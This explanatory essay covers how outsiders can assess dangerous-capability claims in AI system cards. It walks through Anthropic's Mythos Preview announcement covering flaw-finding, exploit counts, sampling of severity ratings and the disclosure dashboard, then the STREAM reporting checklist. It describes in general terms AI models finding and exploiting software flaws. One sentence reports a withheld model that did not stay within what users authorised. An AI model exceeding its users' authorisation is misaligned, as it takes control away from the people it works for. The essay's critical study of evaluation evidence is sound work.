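# Selective detail in AI capability announcements: how outside readers can assess system-card claims about dangerous capabilities

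## What developers publish about dangerous capabilities

AI developers publish a document with most major releases describing how they tested the model and what risks they found. Part of it covers dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could help someone cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer systems or making a biological weapon. Regulators, customers and journalists rely on these documents because few people outside a company can examine a model before it goes on sale. But the company decides which tests to run, which results to publish and how much to disclose about the test conditions. These choices can make a claim look stronger than the evidence behind it, whether the claim is that a model is dangerous or that it is safe to release.

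### The documents

The central document is the system card, which some developers title "model card" or "model report". *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compares eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and traces the form to a proposal for a short sheet on a model's intended use, evaluation data and ethical considerations. By the time Anthropic published its 124-page card for Claude 4, developers had come to use the card to justify a release as well as to describe a model.

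Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 explains that a system card covers one new model and what it changes, while a Risk Report covers all of the company's models at the time of publication and their safeguards. A new Risk Report appears every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026); the August 2026 edition ran to 186 pages and discussed a model that Anthropic had not released. Part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is written as numbered claims, the first of which is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The numbering makes it easier for critics to accept some claims and dispute others.

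Developers use launch posts to sell the product. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* is headed "A new standard for professional work" and covers cybersecurity and safety only after office documents, web design and code style. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the same two models but is organized by type of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In the system card, OpenAI concludes that both models meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, a finding thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

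Developers also publish misuse reports, in which they describe what people have already done with their released models. The report Anthropic (2026) published in September covers cases from December 2025 through August 2026.

The developer's staff write all of these documents and do most of the testing. Anthropic ran most of the Sonnet 5 evaluations in-house, and its Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final judgement on how a model's abilities affect the company's risk assessment.

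### From a test score to a release

Suppose a developer called Larch follows the usual process. Its written policy sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. For hacking, a model reaches the threshold if it finds software flaws as reliably as a professional security tester. Larch tests its new model on 50 programs, each with one flaw that Larch's staff already know about. The model finds 31 of the flaws, or 62%. Professionals working on the same programs found 35, or 70%. Larch concludes that the model is below the threshold and releases it with ordinary safeguards.

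The process consists of a test, a score, a comparison with a threshold, and a decision. Larch made choices at each step, and there are terms for most of those choices.

The professionals' 70% is the baseline, the score of a comparison group. How capable a model looks depends on who is in that group and how long they had. For one test of biological sequence design, Anthropic compared Sonnet 5 with 57 people from what it describes as the leading edge of the American job market for machine learning in biology, and the model would have looked more capable if the comparison group had been students.

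Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance. Suppose Larch's model found only 20 flaws when given a plain request and a single try, but found 31 once Larch built a scaffold, which is software around the model that lets it run programs, split up the work and check its own output. Someone with a better scaffold might get 37. Samadi recounts that OpenAI, in its card for the 2024 model o1, described its results as a lower bound on risk because more prompting, further training, scaffolding or longer runs could bring out more ability.

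Larch's result may also depend on which checkpoint it tested. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model at one point in its training, and Larch may have dozens. Anthropic, which calls checkpoints "snapshots", used several of them for its biological tests of Sonnet 5, along with a "helpful-only" version that lacks the safeguards, and reported the highest score on each test as an estimate of the model's maximum capability. If a Larch checkpoint from before the safety training found 36 of the 50 flaws (72%), just above the professionals, Larch's model would cross the threshold under that rule.

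Uplift is how much better people do a task with the model than without it. If student programmers find 10 of Larch's flaws on their own and 24 with the model's help, the uplift is 14 flaws. Uplift is closer to what people worry about than a model's solo score is, but trials with human participants are expensive. Anthropic ran none for Sonnet 5 because, Anthropic said, the model did not push the frontier of capability. In its misuse report, Anthropic uses the word more loosely to mean the extra speed, scale and depth that AI gave to real attackers. Nobody reran those attacks without the model, so what the attackers would have done without it has to be estimated.

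Showing that a model lacks a capability (ruling it out) is much harder than showing that it has one (ruling it in). A few well-documented successes can establish that a model is able to do something, while a failure may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. Larch's 62% doesn't rule out professional-level skill. According to Samadi, Anthropic's card for Claude 4 describes a case in between, in which the company had not determined that Claude Opus 4 crossed its threshold for weapons of mass destruction but could not rule it out, and released the model with the stronger protections anyway.

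Larch's threshold becomes a number once the professionals have taken the test, but real thresholds tend to be stated in words. Anthropic's upper threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-2, applies to a model that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed to develop novel weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as past the lower threshold, CB-1, which concerns known weapons, but not past CB-2. The stated reason is that the model differed only modestly from an earlier one, Claude Mythos 5.1, and still had several weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. This reasoning may well be sound, but no outsider can recompute the judgement from the scores. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's review of the November 2026 card for a later pair of models, agrees with the verdict on CB-2 but criticises Anthropic for not making clear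 what higher result would have changed it.

Safeguards also make capability claims harder to assess, because a developer can release a dangerous model behind strong protections. According to Samadi's summary, Meta reported that Muse Spark's ability in chemistry and biology had likely reached a high-risk category, but that safeguards reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Assessing such a claim then depends on the safeguards rather than the model. Anthropic writes in the Sonnet 5 card that once it has the necessary protections in place, it may give less detail on whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the answer matters less. That is reasonable for the company's own decision, but it can leave outsiders with less evidence about the most capable models.

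Not every release depends on a threshold. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model was not good enough at staying within what its users had authorised, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

### Two directions of error

A test can miss an ability that a model has (a false negative) or report one that it lacks (a false positive). Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators would make fewer of both errors if they had more access and time. Developers' public claims can err in the same two ways, and the developer has something to gain from each. Overstating a model's danger attracts attention and can justify restricting it to selected customers, while overstating its safety clears it for release.

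Larch could use one test to either play up or play down its model's abilities. Suppose the model found 31 flaws, including 4 of the 15 that professional testers missed. The launch post could say that the model "finds flaws professional testers overlook", while the system card reports performance "below professional level". Both statements would be true, but a reader who saw only one would get an incomplete account of the result. Readers therefore can't assume that companies always exaggerate or always understate. They need to know which way a claim leans, because that determines which missing facts matter. If the claim promotes the model's abilities, those facts are the failed attempts and the human help, and if it reassures readers about safety, they are the things the testers never tried. Even the same reporting rule can lean either way. Taking the best score from several checkpoints is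 cautious when a company is arguing that its model is safe, but flattering when it is advertising what the model can do.

Claims of safety have drawn the sharper academic criticism. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, a paper addressed to a leading machine-learning conference, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidential inversion", in which the more consequential a claim is, the less of its evidence outsiders can reproduce. One of their examples is the statement that an external team found no uplift toward mass-casualty weapons above a threshold. They write that developers almost never publish the test protocol or the reason for choosing that threshold.

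In an early case, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes continuations of any text, in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The company said it would withhold the full model, the training data and the training code because people might use them for fake news, impersonation and spam, and it released a much smaller version instead. Outside readers had benchmark scores, which measured skill with language and not the cost of a disinformation campaign. They also had sample texts, which OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote it had picked by hand, but they could not generate their own from the full model. OpenAI wrote that it was not sure the decision was right, and MIT Technology Review reported that researchers were divided over whether it was a smart precaution or a publicity stunt.

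OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model nine months later, having seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This doesn't prove the warning false, because OpenAI's monitoring was limited. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own account of the episode, explains that the researchers could monitor public forums but could see little of what states or sophisticated criminals were doing. They also suspected that press coverage of the announcement had prompted the talk of misuse they found. The same dispute arose again in 2026, when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* says that the caution may be justified but that it also has "elements of a publicity stunt".

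### Why developers withhold detail

Developers have good reason to leave out some details. If a model has found a flaw in widely used software, publishing the details before the software's makers repair it lets attackers exploit it. A full record of a test of a model's weapons capabilities could teach readers how to develop weapons. Test questions become less useful once they are public, because developers train models on text from the web, and a later model that has seen the answers will score well from memory. Safeguards also need some secrecy. Charnock and colleagues warn that knowledge of the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests could help people get round them.

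Developers also have selfish reasons to leave out details. They want to keep their methods from competitors. They may prefer not to mention a test that went badly, or how many attempts a striking success took.

Outside readers will find it hard to tell why a developer has withheld a particular detail. In its February 2026 report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it redacts text if publishing it would directly increase the risk of misuse, or would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify that. Readers cannot tell from this statement which reason applies to a given redaction, and both may apply at once. In the general Risk Report that Anthropic issued the same month, one entry in the table of contents reads only "[Appendix redacted]", so readers don't even know the appendix's subject.

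Readers can see a redaction, but they notice an omitted detail only if they have some idea of what should be there. Checklists such as STREAM (2025) help with this. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) documents such omissions in cards for models that anyone can download. Their safety sections frequently give a general warning, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", with no test protocol and no account of the failures the developer saw. Secrecy or haste may explain some of these omissions.

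### Three kinds of outsider

Most people have only the published documents. They can check whether Larch's card describes the scaffold, the checkpoint and the baseline, and whether "below professional level" follows from 62% against 70%. They cannot tell what the model would have found with better tools.

Anyone with an account can also query the released model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines this as black-box access, in which the tester sends queries and reads the outputs but sees nothing of the model's inner workings. An account holder could repeat Larch's test with 50 programs of their own. However, the released product is not quite what the developer measured. Its guardrails can hide the full extent of its ability, as Charnock and colleagues point out, and usage limits can stop a tester from collecting enough runs for a statistically meaningful result. According to Anthropic's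 *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A member of the public who sees Fable refuse a hacking task therefore learns something about the safeguards but very little about Mythos.

A few organisations get special access, which can mean an early version of the model, a version without safeguards, or unpublished text. When METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, it drew on five passages missing from the public version and on answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark where a conclusion in its review rests on nonpublic evidence, but readers without access have to trust METR on those conclusions. For a pilot report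 the year before, Anthropic (2025) had asked METR whether the redactions were appropriate, which readers of the public text alone could not have judged. Special access can be brief. Charnock and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo, both outside testers, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

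## Restating a claim and finding what it leaves out

A launch announcement usually combines several claims, and readers tend to believe or dismiss them together. Readers can judge the claims more easily one at a time, after restating each as a plain sentence that says what the model did, how many tries it took, how much human help it had, and what it is being compared with. Any part of that sentence a reader can't fill in is a missing detail.

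Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 is a good case to work through because the company published a lot of technical detail and later released figures that readers can use to test some of it. Anthropic selected about 50 organisations to use the model as part of Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) set out the technical evidence in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. More than 99% of the flaws they had found were still unrepaired, so they held back most of the details and acknowledged that this made some of their claims difficult to verify.

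### Five claims in one announcement

In one sentence, the message was that Anthropic had a model that finds serious software flaws and turns them into attacks, does this without human help and better than any other model, and was too dangerous to release. That sentence contains five claims, and the evidence for them varies a great deal.

The evidence that the model can find flaws is strong. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's makers, because a model cannot have memorised them from its training text. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. For this flaw, they report the whole search, which took 1,000 runs of the model on OpenBSD, cost under $20,000 in total and also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but quoting only that figure would have made the discovery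 look far cheaper than it was because, as Carlini and colleagues warn, nobody could know beforehand which run would succeed.

The claim that the model can exploit flaws in "every major operating system" groups together attacks of very different seriousness. Exploiting a flaw means building a working attack on it, and many flaws never lead to one. The OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash a machine but not take it over. The model also found a flaw in software that cloud providers use to keep their customers' systems separate, but could not build a working attack from it. On Linux, it produced nearly a dozen attacks that give full control to someone who already has an ordinary account. It also found Linux flaws that an attacker could reach over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them. The best public case is FreeBSD, another operating system, where the model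 found a 17-year-old flaw and used it to take complete control of a server from outside.

They also report a broader test, in which they ran the model once on each of about 7,000 entry points (places where a test can feed data into an open-source program) and graded the worst crash on a five-step scale. Mythos Preview reached the top step, full control of the program, on ten targets, while two earlier Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, never did. Mythos Preview also caused 595 crashes on the bottom two steps, at least twice as many as either earlier model. Someone deciding how worried to be needs to know both that ten is a big increase from zero and that it is about one in 700 entry points.

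"Without human help" is true of part of the work. Carlini and colleagues write that nobody intervened between the first request and the finished attack in the FreeBSD case, and that they found almost all of the flaws in the same way. But people had built the scaffold, and outside professionals checked the reports before Anthropic passed them on. The browser attacks involved more help: the model built the groundwork by itself, then staff "worked with Mythos Preview" to make the attacks more severe, in one case until a web page could take over a visitor's operating system. The post also lists an attack that escaped a browser's defences among those the model wrote autonomously. This could be a different attack, but readers can't check because none of the browser attacks were public.

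The claim that no other model can do this is narrower than much of the coverage suggested. Carlini and colleagues compare Mythos Preview only with Anthropic's own models, and they say that models already on sale are "extremely competent" at finding flaws but much weaker at exploiting them. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, points out that Anthropic had already credited Opus 4.6 with finding over 500 zero-days, so finding "thousands" was an increase in number rather than a new ability. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, says it is "just not true" that the model is superior at finding flaws, and complains that uncritical press coverage made this common wisdom. The security company AISLE reproduced many of the published examples with smaller public models.

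The evidence of a lead is better for exploiting flaws. On ExploitBench, a later academic test with 41 environments, Anthropic found that every language model tested could trigger the flaws it was given, but only models from Opus 4.6 onwards made any progress in turning them into attacks. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that Mythos Preview did best on this test and on a second one, ExploitGym. Anthropic ran the Claude models on ExploitBench itself, though the benchmark's creators checked the transcripts. Doing best among the models tested is a weaker claim than being the only model able to do something, and the lead may last only until another company's next release.

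No test result could show that a model is too dangerous to release. Anthropic notes in the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets its capability thresholds, did not require it to hold the model back. It did so because it judged that defenders needed a head start. In May Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a version of a more recent model, for general use. The claim is therefore better restated as "too dangerous to release with the safeguards we have now". A reader could agree or disagree with that claim whether or not they accept everything in the post about finding and exploiting flaws.

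### How selected details make a claim look stronger

A vivid example with no success rate can make a claim look stronger. Carlini and colleagues recount that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a way into a system overnight, and woke up to a complete, working attack. The example shows that this can happen but not how often, because Carlini and colleagues don't say how many engineers tried or how many failed. The risk from unskilled attackers depends a lot on the success rate.

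The account of a test on old Linux flaws is better. The researchers gave the model a list of 100 known flaws from 2024 and 2025, and it picked out 40 that looked exploitable. It then tried to build an attack on each and succeeded with more than half. The researchers wrote up the two attacks that they thought best showed what the model could do. Someone who read only the write-ups might think these attacks were typical, but the other numbers show that they were chosen as the best of more than 20 successes, from a starting list of 100 flaws.

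A qualifier can also sit in a footnote while the number it qualifies is in the main text. According to the main text, Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did it 181 times. A footnote adds that these exploits ran in a test setup without the browser's process sandbox, which keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer, or its other extra defences. None of the 181 would have been enough on its own to take over an ordinary user's machine. The post later states that all the exploits it discusses ran on fully hardened systems. That sentence probably refers only to its own section, but anyone who read it and skipped the footnote would wrongly conclude that it covered the Firefox exploits too.

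The system card adds that Anthropic gave the model 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found and ran it five times on each, for 250 runs. Almost every success relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic repeated the test without those flaws, full success fell from 72.4% of runs to 4.4%, according to *Section 3*, an online guide to the card, although the model still got partial control in most runs.

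The full Firefox claim is that Mythos Preview, starting from crashes an earlier model had found and with the sandbox absent, got full control of the test program in 181 of 250 runs, nearly always through the same two flaws. This is still a huge improvement on Opus 4.6. The result shows that the model reliably picks the most promising flaw and exploits it, but it doesn't show 181 different attacks. Even the security researchers Bruce Schneier and David Lie misread the number. They wrote in The Globe and Mail (and on the blog Schneier on Security, under the title *Mythos and Cybersecurity*) that Mythos had turned flaws "it found" in Firefox into 181 "usable attacks".

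Exact detail about one claim can also make a vaguer claim seem better supported. To show how reliably they can tell real flaws from imaginary ones, Carlini and colleagues report that they once sent 112 flaws to Firefox's developers and that every one proved real. But Opus 4.6 found those flaws, not Mythos Preview, and they were memory errors, which software tools can confirm almost perfectly. The researchers acknowledge that they lose this check with logic flaws, where a program runs without visible error but does something its designers never intended, such as letting a stranger log in without a password. They credit Mythos Preview with finding many logic flaws, but the Firefox result is very little evidence that those are real.

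The post's long walkthroughs of the two Linux attacks have a similar effect. They are good evidence that the model can build a complicated attack on a flaw that is already public, on a machine that leaves on a setting most well-secured machines turn off. The post presents them as stand-ins for attacks on unrepaired flaws, which Anthropic can't describe yet. For several of those, the post contains only hash commitments, short codes that will let anyone check the documents once Anthropic releases them. After pages of convincing technical detail, a reader may forget that it concerns a different set of attacks.

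### From 198 reports to a thousand critical flaws

The post's biggest numbers come from extending a rate found in a small, selected sample. Carlini and colleagues write that they have identified thousands more flaws of high or critical severity, the top two of four levels. The model assigned these ratings itself. Expert contractors checked 198 of its reports and gave the same severity rating in 89% of them, and a rating within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues conclude that if this held for the remaining findings, they would have over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more high-severity ones.

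Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* makes much of the fact that claims of "thousands" rest on just 198 manual reviews. The size of the sample isn't really the problem. For a random sample, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is

1.96 × √(0.89 × 0.11 / 198) ≈ 0.044,

or about 4 points either way. If the contractors had reviewed 198 reports drawn at random, the true rate of agreement would very likely be between 85% and 93%, and the projection would hardly change.

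But by the authors' own account, Anthropic sends the highest-severity findings to the human reviewers, so the reports weren't a random sample. High-severity reports may be easier to rate correctly than doubtful ones with lower ratings. They may also include more that the model overrated, since a rating at the top of the scale can only be wrong by being too high. The margin of error doesn't account for either possibility, and reviewing another 2,000 reports chosen in the same way wouldn't fix that.

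The 89% is also an average over reports of every severity, but the most striking part of the projection concerns only critical flaws. Reviewers could agree with nearly all of the "high" ratings and only half of the "critical" ones, and the average could still be near 89%. There is no published breakdown by severity, and no explanation of how reports that a reviewer rejected altogether, if there were any, were counted.

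The May update gave better figures. By then Anthropic had counted 23,019 suspected flaws in open-source software, and the model had rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from outside firms, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. They therefore rejected more than a third of the ratings they checked, because the flaw either wasn't real or was less serious than the model had rated it. Anthropic multiplied 6,202 by 62.4% and projected nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws.

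This estimate is much better than the one in April because it gives the starting number and corrects for false alarms and exaggerated ratings. It still assumes that the 4,450 unreviewed flaws resemble the reviewed ones. If reviewers took the most convincing cases first, the true total is lower than the estimate. The count of 1,094 doesn't depend on that assumption, and it supports the April claim of many serious flaws. But it combines high and critical flaws, so it can't confirm the thousand critical ones.

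### What the dashboard counts

The dashboard that Anthropic (2026) keeps of its disclosures to open-source projects stood as follows on 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Findings | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw, before any check |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
| Judged valid | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
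| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 | 1,862 after outside review and 3,225 without it |
| Patched | 629 | 12.4% of those reported |

Only 1,862 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic reported had gone through outside review, so the table does not show that outside firms confirmed 6,009 flaws and Anthropic then reported 5,087 of them. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly to maintainers, the people who look after each program, and warns that these may contain false positives. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings.

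The review programme prioritises critical and high-severity findings, so the reviewed 17% is again not a random sample. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the 94.2% rate to all the candidates and conclude that Claude has found almost 36,000 real flaws.

The count of "valid" findings includes duplicates and "won't fix" findings, according to Anthropic's glossary, *About this dashboard* (2026). A duplicate is a real flaw that someone had already reported. A "won't fix" finding is also real, but the maintainer is unlikely to act on it, perhaps because the faulty code can't normally be reached or because the project never promised to guard against that kind of attack. The 94.2% is the precision, or the share of reviewed findings that were real. The valid count covers all four severity levels, so readers also need the severity ratings to know how many dangerous flaws the model found. Anthropic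 calls the valid count only one proxy for impact, and describes the number of patches as more reliable but slow to arrive.

Schneier thought it "weird" that almost none of the flaws in the May figures had been fixed, and suspected something "fishy" in the data. Anthropic had given three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still inside the 90 days that maintainers normally get before publication, some fixes appear without any announcement, and volunteer maintainers were so overloaded that a few had asked the company to slow down. The first reason should have mattered less by November, when many of the reports were over five months old, yet Anthropic still knew of patches for only one reported flaw in eight. A missing patch doesn't show that a flaw is imaginary, so the 629 is best treated as a minimum. It includes only flaws that maintainers thought worth fixing and that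 Anthropic knows about.

Even that minimum covers more than Mythos Preview. The dashboard pools findings from several Claude models, some of them dating from November 2025, so readers can't use it to compare models. Three of its totals also fell between October and November, because Anthropic found that many of its reported findings were duplicates and stopped counting them.

Outsiders have struggled to reconcile the numbers. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares an earlier version of the dashboard with the ledger of individual findings published alongside it. Anthropic's headline figure was 421 patched flaws, but Garrity could find only 202 in the ledger. He works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, though anyone could have repeated his count. Differences like this can come from definitions as well as errors. For example,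 a company could honestly quote either of two figures for Firefox 150. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in that version after scanning the browser with Mythos Preview, but its official advisory credited Claude with three entries in the public catalogue of flaws, according to Expert Insights' *Claude Mythos Finds 271 New Firefox Vulnerabilities* (2026).

### How many severity ratings survived

The November dashboard also shows how reviewers treated each level of severity, which the 89% figure could not. Anthropic compares Claude's ratings with those of the outside firms for 1,868 findings.

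| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 | 302 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 | 1,128 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 | 404 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 | 34 |

The firms agreed exactly with Claude's ratings in 88.0% of cases, almost the same as the 89% in April. But they kept only 170 of its 302 critical ratings, or 56%, compared with 96% of its high ratings. The overall rate is still high because there are nearly four times as many "high" findings as "critical" ones.

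The April projection depends on what share of the model's critical ratings reviewers uphold. The post doesn't give the number of flaws the model had rated critical by then, but suppose it was 1,130. If reviewers upheld 89% of them, about 1,000 critical flaws would be left. If they upheld 56%, there would be about 640. In the November table, seven months later, the firms rated 189 findings critical, including the few they moved up from lower levels. That is far short of the claimed total of over a thousand, but most candidates haven't been reviewed, so the claim could still turn out to be true.

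The table probably also makes the model look better than it is. It covers only findings in the disclosure ledger, which are those Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Anthropic prioritizes serious findings, so those that a firm had downgraded to "low" or rejected were less likely to be included. In the May figures, reviewers confirmed 62.4% of the model's high and critical ratings as high or critical, compared with 96% in the November table. Claude may have become better at rating flaws over the summer, but much of the gap could come from leaving out findings that were downgraded or rejected.

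Maintainers have judged Claude's severity ratings more harshly than the firms have. Garrity found that, among findings both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity levels and the maintainers put 51.3% there. Some of the disagreement comes from different standards. Anthropic notes that projects apply their own severity rules, which Claude doesn't see, so one maintainer may rate a flaw critical when another would rate it low. Still, the maintainers know how people use their software, and they judged nearly half of these flaws not to be severe.

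For example, Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. According to Garrity, curl's maintainers rejected three as false positives and classed one as an ordinary bug, leaving one real vulnerability. *Mythos Finds a Curl Vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), by curl's lead developer, is still fairly positive. Stenberg says the same report also described about twenty ordinary bugs very clearly, with "barely any false positives", though he adds that earlier AI tools had found more problems in curl than Mythos did. The model's false-positive rate was therefore three in five for the reported vulnerabilities but very low for the ordinary bugs.

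### The highlight reel

In their April essay, Schneier and Lie complained that the public had seen "a highlight reel of spectacular successes" and could not tell whether it was representative. They mainly wanted to know how often the model raises false alarms. Researchers had found that models that catch nearly every real flaw also report plausible flaws in sound code. Skilled people still need to sort through the output of such a model, which makes it less useful to defenders and less dangerous in the hands of amateurs. Schneier and Lie thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly, but they argued for independent audits and for requiring developers to publish overall performance figures.

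The dashboard later provided some of the missing information. Outside firms reviewed 6,376 findings and rejected 367, a false-alarm rate of 5.8%. Schneier and Lie had asked for this kind of overall figure, and it makes it unlikely that the model's most serious reports are mostly false alarms.

The published numbers don't give the false-alarm rate for the model's unfiltered output, which was the question asked, because nobody outside Anthropic has reviewed the other 31,590 candidates as part of the programme. If those have the same false-alarm rate as the reviewed ones, about 2,200 of all the candidates are false alarms. If half of them are false alarms, the total is about 16,000, or 43% of everything the model flagged. The published numbers fit either case. Anthropic could narrow this down with little extra work by asking the firms to review 300 random candidates, which would give the overall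 rate to within about 6 points.

Schneier and Lie also expected the model to do best on the kind of software it had seen most in training, such as popular open-source projects, and worse on medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking systems. The dashboard can't address this worry because it covers only open-source projects. However, the Anthropic system card includes one relevant test, in which an outside tester reported that Mythos Preview failed to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control network within the limit set for the run.

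The dashboard also doesn't record how often the model tried and failed to build an attack. Its numbers are about finding flaws, which was already the best-supported claim. To assess the claim that worried people most, that the model can turn those flaws into working attacks, outsiders still have to rely on the April post, the system card, the exploit benchmarks and tests by outside organisations such as the UK AI Security Institute.

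## Listing what a report discloses and omits

A reader could easily study Anthropic's dashboard without noticing that it has no column for failed attacks. Such gaps are easier to spot with a list of what a good report contains. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out such a list in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its 28 criteria, in six groups, cover chemistry and biology benchmarks, which are tests where a model works through a fixed set of questions or tasks. McCaslin and colleagues think the criteria would be fairly easy to extend to hacking or AI research, but warn that they aren't sufficient for uplift trials or for red-teaming, in which experts probe a model more freely.

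Each criterion has a minimum and a longer set of details. A report scores one point for giving all or most of the longer set, half a point for the minimum alone, and nothing for less. Information counts only if it is in the report, so a developer gets no credit for a human score that readers would have to look up in someone else's paper. Developers can leave out hazardous details without losing points only if they give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement about them. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for outside scrutiny only if it fully meets every criterion.

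### What the six groups cover

Larch's hacking test, in which the model found 31 of 50 flaws and professionals found 35, shows what each group of criteria is for.

To meet the three criteria on threat relevance, Larch would have to describe the attacker it is worried about, specify which scores would rule the capability in or out, and print a sample task with an answer. Without these, readers can't tell whether the 50 flaws resemble the ones a real attacker would look for or come from a textbook. In McCaslin and colleagues' made-up example of good reporting, a developer decides beforehand that a score below 60% on a multiple-choice laboratory test is strong evidence against expert-level skill, because science undergraduates score 60%. A higher score would be only weak evidence of danger, since answering questions is easier than helping with real laboratory work.

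Nine criteria cover how the developer built and graded the test, including the number of questions, the form of the answers and the origin of the answer key. Three apply only if people grade the answers, and another three only if a model does. Answer keys contain mistakes, and multiple-choice options can hint at the answer. Automated graders are also biased. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which models gave higher marks to answers from their own model family. If Larch's model had graded its own flaw reports, the figure of 31 would mean little unless human graders had checked it.

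The three criteria on elicitation cover the model version, the safeguards that were active, and the prompts, tools and computing time the model was given. A low score may only mean that the model refused to answer. But safeguards don't always lower scores. On two chemistry and biology tests, the version of OpenAI's o1 with safeguards did better than the version without them.

A developer reporting model performance should give the typical or best score, the uncertainty, the number of runs, and any results under changed conditions. Larch's 31 out of 50 has a margin of error of about 13 points, by the same formula as for Anthropic's 198 reviews. If the 50 programs were a random sample, the model's true rate could plausibly be from 49% to 75%. The professionals' 70% falls inside that range, so the claim that the model is below professional level is weaker than it looks. The number of runs also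 affects comparisons between reports. The online essay *toward a better evaluations ecosystem* describes how OpenAI went from 64 tries per question to 8 on a mathematics benchmark between o1 and o3, and how Anthropic switched between averages of 5 and 10 runs on a science benchmark. Neither benchmark tests dangerous capabilities, but the same changes would spoil comparisons on tests that do.

Five criteria cover baselines. If people took the test, the report should describe who they were, how they scored and what conditions they worked under, because tired or unmotivated participants produce a low baseline and make the model look more dangerous than it is. If nobody took it, the developer should explain why and offer another comparison. Comparing a model only with earlier models is risky because each release may look like a small step while the absolute level of capability becomes alarming,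 which McCaslin and colleagues call a "ratcheting" effect.

The last five criteria concern interpretation. The developer should connect its conclusion to the evidence, state what results would have overturned that conclusion, and predict how much better the model might perform within a few months of release. It should also disclose how long staff had to consider the results before release and whether they disagreed. A developer that never commits to what would overturn its conclusion can change its standard after seeing the scores. If staff had only two days to consider the results, they may have missed something.

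### The position in spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out between April and June 2025. For most tests, two of them separately scored every criterion and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements, and took a majority vote in the few cases where they couldn't agree. Because time was short, only one of them scored the Gemini report before the meeting. They sent their scores to the companies' safety teams for comment.

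All three markers had helped to write the STREAM checklist, so they knew what each criterion meant. A newcomer might have marked differently, and the three accept that reasonable people could disagree with some of their judgements.

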